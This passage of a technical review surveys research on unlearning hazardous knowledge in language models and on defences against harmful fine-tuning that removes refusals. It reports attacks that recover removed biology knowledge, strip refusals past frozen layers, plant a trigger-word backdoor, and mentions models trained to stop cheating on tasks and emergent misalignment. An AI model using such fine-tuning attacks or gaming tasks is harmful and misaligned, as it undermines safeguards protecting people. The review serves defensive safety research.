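The second experiment is closer to real use. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier provided the labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

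The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training on the full data would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
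| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, though far more than the weak one. The filtered models did better on general topics than the ordinarily trained model because the same compute went to fewer subjects. SGTM's 5% penalty on general topics (the main text gives 6%) would be a large expense for a company training a frontier model. Shilov and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they removed military history instead of biology.

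SGTM's model was already poor at biology before the reserved weights were deleted, with a penalty of 85%. Those weights had evidently learned little biology, perhaps because there were so few of them. In this form SGTM works much like filtering the training data, since the model never learns most of the biology. With more reserved neurons and looser masks, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. That version would suit a developer who wants to offer the full model to vetted researchers and the reduced one to everyone else.

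### How quickly the knowledge comes back

To test recovery, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mix of biology and other text. They counted the steps until the model predicted biology text as well as a model trained normally on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
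| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker therefore had to supply about two-thirds as much biology as SGTM had kept out of the core, compared with a tenth for RMU. This is good evidence that SGTM removes knowledge, while RMU mostly hides it. However, RMU was the only method tested that acts on a finished model. An attacker who wants one dangerous skill may also need far less text than one trying to recover a whole subject.

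SGTM was no harder to reverse than filtering. It took 25 more steps to reverse than the weak filter, but that gap may reflect only how often the loss was measured, since every figure in the table is a multiple of 25. Some of SGTM's resistance could also come from its weaker general ability. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to recover as the weak filter, and its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

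Matching data filtering means less if filtering is easy to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with 1 billion weights. They then attacked the model by training it on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, with whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. The attack took about 100,000 tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. When they also trained the model at regular intervals to predict some of the removed documents badly, the attack took 2.09 million tokens.

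Both figures are far smaller than the 92 million in the Wikipedia test. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so the filtered one could catch up partly by learning the style of medical papers. The learning rate probably matters too. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, likewise found that how quickly a filtered model recovers depends on how the attacker sets up training. Neither group tested routing, but a method that imitates filtering may well share these weaknesses.

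Shilov and colleagues used models too small to test for dangerous abilities, so all these results concern how well a model predicts text. The researchers also expect that an attacker could supply the missing information in a prompt, without any fine-tuning, as is possible with models trained on filtered data.

### Routing at up to 5 billion weights

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of routing from the start of training. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. For example, every batch of virology data updates the virology module, but only some of those batches, half in the main experiment, also update the core weights. The separation is therefore looser than SGTM's.

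Roland and colleagues trained seven models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, treating virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the sensitive subjects. At every size, deleting modules gave nearly the same result as filtering the data, even after they fine-tuned the models on about 0.5 million tokens of the removed subject. The larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size and recovered less of the difference.

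That trend is only partly reassuring. Roland and colleagues note in their summary that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The attack also stayed the same size while the training data grew, so it became weaker relative to the data. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

The comparison with LoRA suggests that the masks may not be needed. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each sensitive subject. Removing an adapter worked about as well as deleting a GRAM module, and the two methods used the same amount of training compute. The robustness seems to come from not training the core weights on the unwanted text, which a developer with good labels can do without routing.

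Routing has a clearer advantage when labels are missing. With half the labels hidden at random, GRAM's model predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. A real classifier, however, is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may also be the ones that absorption handles worst. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

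In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 32 billion weights, but they removed a tendency to cheat on tasks rather than a body of knowledge. Cloud is an author of all these routing papers, from the original to this one, so the later ones are not independent replications.

### Adding removable weights to a finished model

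Training from scratch is expensive, and most developers already have a model that contains harmful knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), none of whom are authors on the other groups' papers, tried to move knowledge out of already trained models, including Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma 4 26B. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

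Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the old experts whose frequency of use rises most between general text and hazardous text. They then continue training with masks, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. Extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts. Finally, they delete the new experts and use RMU to clean up what remains.

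The next table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
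| The same, after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the new experts removed only part of the knowledge. On Intern-S2, deleting the same number of old experts at random had almost no effect, so the new experts held some of the knowledge. But masks alone can't erase what the old experts learned before masking began. With the gradient mask and none of the other additions, accuracy on Intern-S2 after deletion was still 68.4%.

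RMU brought the scores close to chance, but fine-tuning Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned their scores almost exactly to the level after deletion alone. In those two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the effect of RMU but not the effect of deletion, even though the fine-tuning data contained no biology.

Jin and colleagues emphasise a better result, in which Qwen3.5 scored only 42.8% after the same fine-tuning. In that run, they kept the new experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, so the experts absorbed some of the returning knowledge. A developer can use this method before release, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the 63.0% is a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning would do after release. Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the reduced models on hazardous biology, which an attacker would do.

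## Whether other harmful directions remain: the random-subspace experiment

A defence that blocks a few directions leaves most of a model's weight space unrestricted. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu and colleagues argue that this is why such defences fail: the optimiser can lower the harmful loss along directions orthogonal to the blocked ones, so training can satisfy the restriction and still remove the model's refusals. Their main evidence is an experiment with random subspaces, supported by two proofs. The experiment shows that harmful training succeeds almost anywhere in the weight space of an ordinary model, but not that it would still succeed after a defence had blocked the directions that matter most.

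### Eight random subspaces

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data using a restricted form of LoRA. A rank-1 LoRA changes each weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = B A^\top$$

where $A$ has one entry for each input to the layer and $B$ has one for each output. $A$ determines which mixture of the inputs the update responds to, and $B$ determines what it adds to the outputs. Ordinary LoRA trains both. Lu and colleagues drew $A$ at random, froze it and trained only $B$, so the optimiser could not turn the update towards an easier direction.

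Lu and colleagues did this eight times with different random vectors. Every run ended with a harmful score above 65, close to the 67.8 that the undefended model reached in their main test with an unrestricted rank-16 LoRA. The cosine similarity between any two of the eight weight changes was below 0.01 in absolute value. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, because a random search would almost certainly fail if they were sparse.

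They mention no defence when describing these runs, so they seem to have attacked an ordinary aligned model. The runs therefore show that an attacker can choose from many routes, but not whether any of them gets past Booster, SafeGrad or another defence.

Rank-1 LoRA is also less restrictive than its name suggests. The linear layers in each of the model's 32 blocks have a combined 43,008 outputs. If the runs adapted every linear layer, as Lu and colleagues' standard setup does, $B$ contained about 1.4 million trainable numbers. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) likewise notes that rank-1 LoRA still trains millions of parameters in a model with 7 billion weights.

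Ordinary tasks can need far fewer than 1.4 million trained numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained 200 numbers, projected at random into the full weight space of a small language model, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. Supervised training, the kind used in harmful fine-tuning, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger, but these were still far smaller than 1.4 million numbers. Success in a random subspace is therefore normal for fine-tuning and is weak evidence about harm specifically.

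### What the two propositions prove

The first proposition is that two weight changes built from independent random $A$ vectors are almost certainly close to orthogonal, whatever the optimiser does with $B$. Their cosine similarity is a product:

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(B_1, B_2) \cdot \cos(A_1, A_2)$$

The second factor is close to zero for any two high-dimensional random vectors, so the design of the experiment guaranteed the low similarities. They would have been just as low if all eight runs had learned the same $B$.

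This may be roughly what happened. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA on one task from five random starting points and found that the learned $B$ matrices were similar, while the $A$ matrices differed. They also found that freezing a random $A$ reduces performance only slightly on ordinary tasks. If the eight harmful runs learned similar $B$ vectors, each update changed the layer's output in much the same direction, and a defence that blocked a few output directions might have stopped all eight. Lu and colleagues report the similarity of the whole updates, but not of the $B$ vectors alone.

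The second proposition is that a random subspace almost certainly contains a downhill direction for the harmful loss. If $G$ is the harmful gradient of one weight matrix, the gradient for $B$ is $GA$, which is zero only if $A$ is orthogonal to every row of $G$. A random vector satisfies that condition with probability zero. Lu and colleagues extend the result to defended models by treating a defence as a fixed set of blocked input directions and replacing $G$ with the part of it that the defence leaves.

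The proof is correct, but it only requires the remainder to be above zero. If a defence removed 99% of the squared length of the harmful gradient, the remaining slope would be a tenth as steep, and the proposition would still apply as it does with no defence. So we can't use the proposition to tell a very good defence from a useless one. It also doesn't apply when the remainder is exactly zero. GuardSpace's projector achieves this on the prompts used to build it, provided their null space is exact.

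### A gentler slope and a possible dead end

A random subspace also makes the harmful loss fall more slowly as the weights move. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, a random $A$ of length 1 keeps on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of the harmful gradient, so the slope is about 1/64 as steep, and the weights have to move about 64 times as far for the same initial fall in the loss.

This was probably not much of an obstacle in the experiment. Lu and colleagues describe drawing each entry of $A$ from a standard normal distribution, which gives the vector a length of about 64. A plain gradient step then moves the weights 64 times as far as an unrestricted step would, which makes up for the gentler slope. A defence that penalises distance, as AsFT's penalty largely does, would hinder such a detour much more, but the experiment included no such penalty.

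Even if a small first step lowers the loss, training may not reach a low loss. Suppose the harmful loss is $(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2$ and training starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 2. If the optimiser can move only along the direction (0.8, −0.6), a small first step lowers the loss, but the lowest point on that line is (0.16, −0.12), where the loss is still 1.96. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition is only local and rely on the eight runs to show that training reaches a low loss.

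In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers in random subspaces of different sizes. The chance of reaching a given loss jumped sharply from 0 to 1 once the subspace had enough dimensions. A lower target loss required more dimensions, and a better starting point required fewer. An aligned language model probably has a good starting point for harmful fine-tuning, since it learned much of the content of harmful answers before its refusal training. With 1.4 million dimensions, it is unsurprising that all eight runs succeeded.

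### Orthogonal routes through one direction

The reason for this threshold counts against Lu and colleagues' conclusion. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a given point will almost always miss another line but almost always meet a plane. The larger the set of low-loss weights, the fewer dimensions a random search needs to reach it. According to *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026), a small random subspace can be enough when the low-loss region is wide in most directions and constrained along relatively few. We should therefore expect searches in random subspaces to succeed reliably if the harmful loss depends mainly on a limited number of directions.

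In an extreme case, a layer has 4,096 weights and the harmful loss depends only on the first. A random direction typically has a component along that weight of about 1/64 of its length, so moving 64 units in that direction changes the first weight by about 1. Eight random runs would all succeed, and freezing the first weight would stop all of them, even though their updates would be nearly orthogonal. The shared component adds only about 1/4,096 to the cosine similarity of any pair.

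Real harmful losses surely depend on more than one direction, and "relatively few" could still mean many thousands. Lu and colleagues didn't vary the number of trained parameters, so we can't use their experiment to narrow this down. A direct test of their argument would repeat the eight runs twice, once with a defence's chosen directions blocked and once with matched random directions blocked.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing the alignment directions from updates worked no better than removing randomly chosen ones, which supports Lu and colleagues. But they edited the updates after training had finished, so the optimiser could not adapt by using other directions.

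### Defences that keep a block in place

The proof assumes that a defence blocks a fixed subspace. This fits SaLoRA and GuardSpace much better than the other methods discussed here. It doesn't fit Booster or gradient routing, the two methods that Lu and colleagues cite for it, because neither blocks any direction during the user's training. It doesn't fit SafeGrad either, because SafeGrad recomputes its direction at every step.

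SaLoRA's results support the redundancy argument. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when 5% of the training data was openly harmful, attacks succeeded 94–96% of the time with ordinary LoRA, and with SaLoRA 84% of the time on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. SaLoRA did well on harmless data, with the Llama model refusing 99% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. GuardSpace did much better in its own tests, so the choice of subspace seems to matter a lot.

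It also matters whether the training data rewards the harm directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned as a side effect of narrow fine-tuning. Removing one subspace from the model's activations throughout training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Other routes to misalignment may have remained, but the optimiser could fit the training data without them. When the data consists of harmful answers, every route that makes those answers more likely lowers the loss.

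### Freezing more than half of the layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, blocked changes to part of the model during the attack, which the random-subspace experiment did not do. They first looked for the part of the network where harmful fine-tuning had broken refusals. They ran a broken model and its original side by side and copied the original's activations into the broken model at one layer, for every word of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned when they did this at about layer 15. They then froze layers 0 to 17 of the original model, 18 of its 32 layers, and repeated the attack on the rest.

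Before the attack, the model refused 92–96% of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples, it refused at most 1%, whether or not the layers were frozen. With the layers frozen, refusals returned only when Lee and colleagues copied the activations at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to layers that the attack could still change. Freezing also failed on the other five models they tested.

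This is stronger evidence for redundancy than the eight random runs, because the attack succeeded with more than half of the layers frozen. Freezing still helped somewhat. Pooled across the six models, the share of answers that a moderation model rated safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing also preserved refusals when there were few harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals survived training on ten harmful examples but not on 25. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% this fell to 8–14%.

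A second experiment tested directions instead of layers. After a short attack on the attention layers of four models, Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest directions from each matrix's weight change, and the models again refused 76–100% of harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning therefore relied heavily on a few directions by default. They next attacked Llama-3.1-8B with an extra loss term that penalised concentration in the strongest direction. This attack was just as harmful, but the top two directions held 15% of the update's energy, compared with about 60% in a standard attack, and removing them restored no refusals.

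So the optimiser could spread the damage over other directions when the loss function favoured it. An attacker needs control of the loss function to do this, which most fine-tuning services don't allow. A defence that blocks the strongest directions during training might also push the optimiser towards other directions, even if the attacker doesn't control the loss, but Lee and colleagues removed the strongest directions only after training.

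### Holding distance or drift constant

Lu and colleagues also tested two simpler ideas, that a model stays safe if its weights stay close to those of the original aligned model, and that it stays safe if its activations do. In the first test, they trained on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance fell slightly from 0.90 to 0.88. Unrestricted training on SST-2 moved the weights by more than 2, so the harmful model stayed closer to the original than a harmless one did.

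The distance can stay constant while the weights keep moving, because many points lie equally far from the start. In the two-weight example, the changes (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.88) are almost the same length but at right angles.

The second test penalised changes in the activations at every layer. The drift, averaged over layers, stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Shrinking changes in some layers could have masked a growing change in another.

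Both tests show that a provider can't judge safety from the total size of a change. They are weaker evidence that limits on size can't work, because Lu and colleagues report only one penalty strength for each. A model whose weights can't move at all stays safe, so a tight enough limit must work, though it may also stop the model from learning the user's task. Neither test blocked a chosen direction, so they don't show how an optimiser would respond to gradient projection.

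### Anchoring the final hidden state

Lu and colleagues' alternative, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), restricts the model's last internal result instead of its weights. The final hidden state is the list of numbers $h$ that the last layer passes to the output layer. The output layer gives each possible next token $t$ the score

$$\text{score}(t) = h^\top w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. If $h$ stays the same, so do the probabilities, however much the earlier layers have changed.

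Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the aligned model on a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and stores the final hidden state at the end of each prompt. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for moving away from these stored states:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|h(x_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_k)\|^2$$

The main experiments used eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$. With 10% harmful data, the average harmful score over four tasks was 5.7 with SBR and 70.7 without a defence, while average task performance differed by at most 0.1 points. Raising the harmful share to 30% had little effect, and the highest score on any of three models was 10.3. A single anchor lowered the score to about 6. Eight anchors added about 7% to the computation.

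Lu and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the harmful score depended heavily on the choice of layer.

| Layer with the penalty | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 76.8 |
| 30 | 55.9 |
| 32 (last) | 5.8 |

With the penalty at layer 30, two layers could still change the result, and that was enough to restore most of the harm. This fits the findings of Lee and colleagues, who froze all but the last one or two layers. Refusal rates still fell to 0–13% in four of their six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, although the two OLMo models kept rates of 33–96%.

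The formula for the scores guarantees safety only on the anchors. Protection on other harmful prompts depends on how similar their hidden states are to those of the anchors. With a question about making a homemade bomb as the anchor, the average squared distance was about 2.5 to other harmful prompts and 6.8 to harmless ones. But the harmless prompts came from SST-2 and don't resemble requests. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder comparison and would also show whether SBR makes a model refuse too much. An attacker could try to get around SBR by writing harmful requests that look unlike the anchors. In the one test of this kind, the attacker taught the model to comply only when a request ended with a trigger word, and SBR still reduced the harmful score on those requests from 65.7 to 4.7.

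The penalty also acts directly on only the first token of the answer, since the stored state comes from the end of the prompt. An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that controlling how an answer begins prevents many harmful answers but not all. They took two models that had lost their refusals through harmless fine-tuning and made every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with more refusal training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. A user who can write the opening of the model's answer could also skip the protected token. Lu and colleagues say that SBR doesn't directly address jailbreaks of this sort, which don't change the weights.

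SBR resembles SafeGrad's KL loss without the projection, a setup SafeGrad did not test. Its low scores suggest, as SPARD's did, that adding a good safety gradient may be enough.

Like AsFT, SBR adds a penalty to the loss, so it works only if the provider runs the training and controls the loss function. The provider must also keep the output layer frozen, because changing the vectors $w_t$ would change the model's answers even if every hidden state stayed at its anchor.

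## Theoretical limits: curvature and slowed training

Two theoretical papers from February 2026 argue that certain kinds of defence are bound to fail. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* examines defences that keep training away from the directions that refusals depend on. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that slow harmful training. Both arguments rest on curvature, the rate at which a gradient changes as the weights move. Curvature is zero on a straight slope and high in a narrow valley, where the walls get steeper with every small step to the side.

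### How a safe start can become unsafe

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, even though a random weight change should do almost no harm if safety depends on few directions. With 1,000 such directions in a model with 7 billion weights, only about one seven-millionth of a random change's squared length would lie in them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* explains the weakened refusals by curvature, which may turn the user's gradient towards the sensitive directions as the weights move, even if the gradient was at right angles to them when training started.

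The paper measures damage as the fall in the log-probability of ideal answers to safety prompts. For a small weight change $\Delta w$,

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta w^\top F\, \Delta w$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a step in each direction changes the model's answers to those prompts. The formula assumes that the original model already answers them ideally.

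The argument applies when three things hold, which together make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the curvature in $F$ lies in a few directions, and each of those has a curvature of at least $\lambda$.
2. Initial orthogonality: the user's gradient $g$ has almost no component in those directions at the start.
3. Curvature coupling: the user's gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds. Formally, $\|F^{1/2} P H g\| \geq \gamma$, where $P$ projects onto the sensitive directions and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the user's loss.

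The paper proves that the weights then drift into the sensitive directions by an amount proportional to $t^2$, where $t$ is training time (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps). Damage depends on the square of the drift, so the paper concludes that damage grows as $t^4$.

This law describes training on harmless data. Training on openly harmful data moves the weights along the sensitive directions from the first step, so the drift grows as $t$ and the damage as $t^2$, even without curvature.

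### An example with a task weight and a safety weight

Let two weights, $x$ and $y$, both start at 0. The user's loss is $-x - cxy$ and the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, so only $y$ affects safety. The user's gradient at the start is (−1, 0), and the first step changes only $x$. But the second entry of the gradient is $-cx$, which grows as $x$ grows. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is increasing at a rate of about $ct$, so

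$$y \approx \frac{ct^2}{2}, \qquad \text{safety loss} \approx \frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 10$, $y$ is about 0.1 at $t = 1$ and 0.4 at $t = 2$, and the safety loss rises from 0.05 to 0.8. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. A provider who tested the model early in training would find almost nothing wrong.

In this example $\gamma = c\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the damage is $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. The paper states its law with an extra factor of $\lambda$, but its proof gives $\gamma^2 t^4$.

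### A gap in the proof

The $t^4$ law doesn't follow from the three conditions. The formula for damage is an approximation, and its error can be as large as the cube of the distance the weights have moved. That distance grows as $t$, so the error can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. The proof subtracts this error and then drops it.

The error matters when the safe region is curved. Changing the safety loss in the example to $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(y - \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2)^2$ leaves the Fisher matrix at the starting point unchanged, so all three conditions still hold with the same $\gamma$. But the safe weights now lie along the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, and ordinary training follows it almost exactly, so the safety loss at $t = 2$ is about 0.001 instead of 0.8. Curvature can therefore keep training inside the safe region as well as push it out.

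An appendix to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* considers sensitive directions that rotate during training. The law then holds only if the coupling $\gamma$ is larger than a constant $\rho$ that bounds the effect of the rotation. The rotation term grows as $t^2$, as fast as the drift, although the main text describes the effect as constant factors and lower-order corrections.

Nobody has measured $\gamma$ or $\rho$ in a real model, so we don't know whether the requirement holds. The paper describes the second-order calculation as taking too much compute to be practical. That seems too pessimistic for $Hg$, which can be estimated from two gradients by taking the change in the user's gradient over a small step along that gradient and dividing it by the step length. Booster's gradient-norm penalty uses the same kind of difference.

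### Experiments on seven datasets

The paper's experiments test the first condition and a measure of overlap. To estimate the Fisher matrix, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and randomly compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few directions dominated in every part of the network. This is partly automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100.

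In Guo and colleagues' starting model, curvature was concentrated for both refusals and science questions, but more so for refusals. The strongest direction held 49% of the curvature among the top 64 directions for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* then reports experiments that fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests.

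| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 riskiest examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
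| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

The paper reports that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness and presents this as confirmation that degradation is unavoidable. But the Llama model's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or maths, marginally below its original score.

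The overlap measure is $\Delta w^\top F \Delta w$, twice the estimated damage. When all the weights were trained, the measure separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, except for the riskiest Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. The paper presents the measure as a way to assess risk using only the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. However, $\Delta w$ is the weight change after fine-tuning, so a provider would have to run the fine-tuning first.

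None of this tests the curvature argument directly. A large overlap at the end of training could come from a gradient that changed direction during training or from one that pointed the wrong way from the start. Telling these apart would require tracking the drift during training and checking whether it grows as $t^2$.

### Projecting at every step

The theorem assumes ordinary gradient flow, in which the weights always move directly against the user's gradient. A projection defence changes that movement. In the original two-weight example, removing the $y$ component at every step keeps $y$ at exactly zero, however long training lasts. $x$ still grows, so the user's loss keeps falling. The same is true of any fixed subspace, because the sum of movements orthogonal to it is also orthogonal to it. Curvature may turn the user's gradient towards the subspace, but the projection removes that component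 at each step.

The proof therefore doesn't cover continual projection. It counts against defences that use only the original weights, such as screening methods that score every training example once before fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* partly acknowledges this when it describes the drift as inevitable "unless projections are continuously updated", but its abstract lists null-space projections among the approaches that fall short.

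If the optimiser applies the projected step exactly, projection fails only when it removes the wrong direction. This can happen when the right direction changes during training. In the example with the curved safe region, removing the $y$ component at every step keeps $y$ at zero while the safe curve bends away from it. The safety loss becomes $\lambda c^2 x^4/8$, so the fixed projection causes damage that unprotected training avoided.

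In this example, the sensitive direction at any point is $(-cx, 1)$. If the provider re-estimates it continuously, the weights follow the safe curve and there is no damage. With $n$ estimates evenly spaced in $x$, the damage is $1/n^2$ of the damage with a single estimate, so ten estimates cut it by 99%.

Projection can also fail because the provider estimates the direction poorly. In the earlier example of a straight safe region, with $c = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 10$, if the provider removes a direction tilted about 6 degrees away from $y$, each unit of movement in $x$ shifts $y$ by about 0.1. The safety loss at $t = 1$ is then about 0.05 with or without projection. At $t = 2$ it is about 0.2 with projection and 0.8 without. Before $t = 1$, the loss is higher with this projection than with none. SafeGrad's conflict test would reduce errors of both kinds because it uses a fresh alignment gradient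 at every step, but that gradient can still be a poor estimate.

### Whether real safety directions move

LoRA makes some movement almost certain. Its update is a product $BA$, and $B$ normally starts at zero, so changing $A$ has no effect on the model's answers at first. A subspace of LoRA parameters estimated at that point contains no directions in $A$, even though $A$ affects the answers as soon as $B$ is no longer zero. GuardSpace avoids this problem by restricting the product instead of $A$ and $B$ separately.

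The sensitive directions also appear to change in strength. Guo and colleagues found that refusal training reduced the largest Fisher curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on harmless data then flattened the middle layers further, while curvature rose elevenfold in part of the last layer. A defence that used the original measurements to choose where to intervene could overlook the last layer.

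But curvature along a direction can increase without the direction changing, and these figures don't distinguish between the two changes. The curvature estimate also depends on how likely the refusals are. For a single word with probability $p$, the squared gradient with respect to that word's output score is $(1-p)^2$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.0001 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Refusal training would shrink the estimate for this reason alone, and losing refusals would raise it again. The elevenfold increase may therefore partly result from the loss of refusals.

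In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the closest thing to a practical test of a periodically updated subspace. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, and used 500 examples to re-estimate the safety subspace after each subject. Within a subject, the subspace stayed fixed for three passes over 5,000 examples. A combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 85.2, whereas it fell to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA and 67.4 with SafeGrad. Average performance on the three subjects was 61.4, against 62.7 for ordinary LoRA.

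This is encouraging, but projection was only part of the defence. *SafeAnchor* also adds a KL loss like SafeGrad's and runs extra safety training when refusals drop too far, which happened after 3 of 15 rounds of fine-tuning. Guo, Wu and Yiu included that check because they expected indirect effects on safety to build up despite the projection. Sun and colleagues instead refresh their subspace at regular intervals during training. How often a provider has to refresh a safety subspace is still unknown.

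### Curvature and the speed of training

Rosati and colleagues address a different problem, in which a developer changes a model once, before publishing its weights, so that harmful fine-tuning takes as many steps as possible. They focus on raising the curvature because they see problems with two alternatives. Bad local minima that would trap the optimiser are rare and hard to find. Moving the weights further from harmful ones has worked poorly, because a pre-trained model is already close to weights that suit most tasks.

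High curvature slows training by limiting the learning rate. If the largest curvature of a loss is $L$, plain gradient descent can diverge at learning rates above $2/L$, and the standard choice is $1/L$. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$ has a largest curvature of 100, so the standard learning rate is 0.01. At that rate, $b$ shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. If the curvature along $a$ rises to 10,000, the standard rate falls to 0.0001 and $b$ needs about 23,000 steps, although the slope along $b$ hasn't changed.

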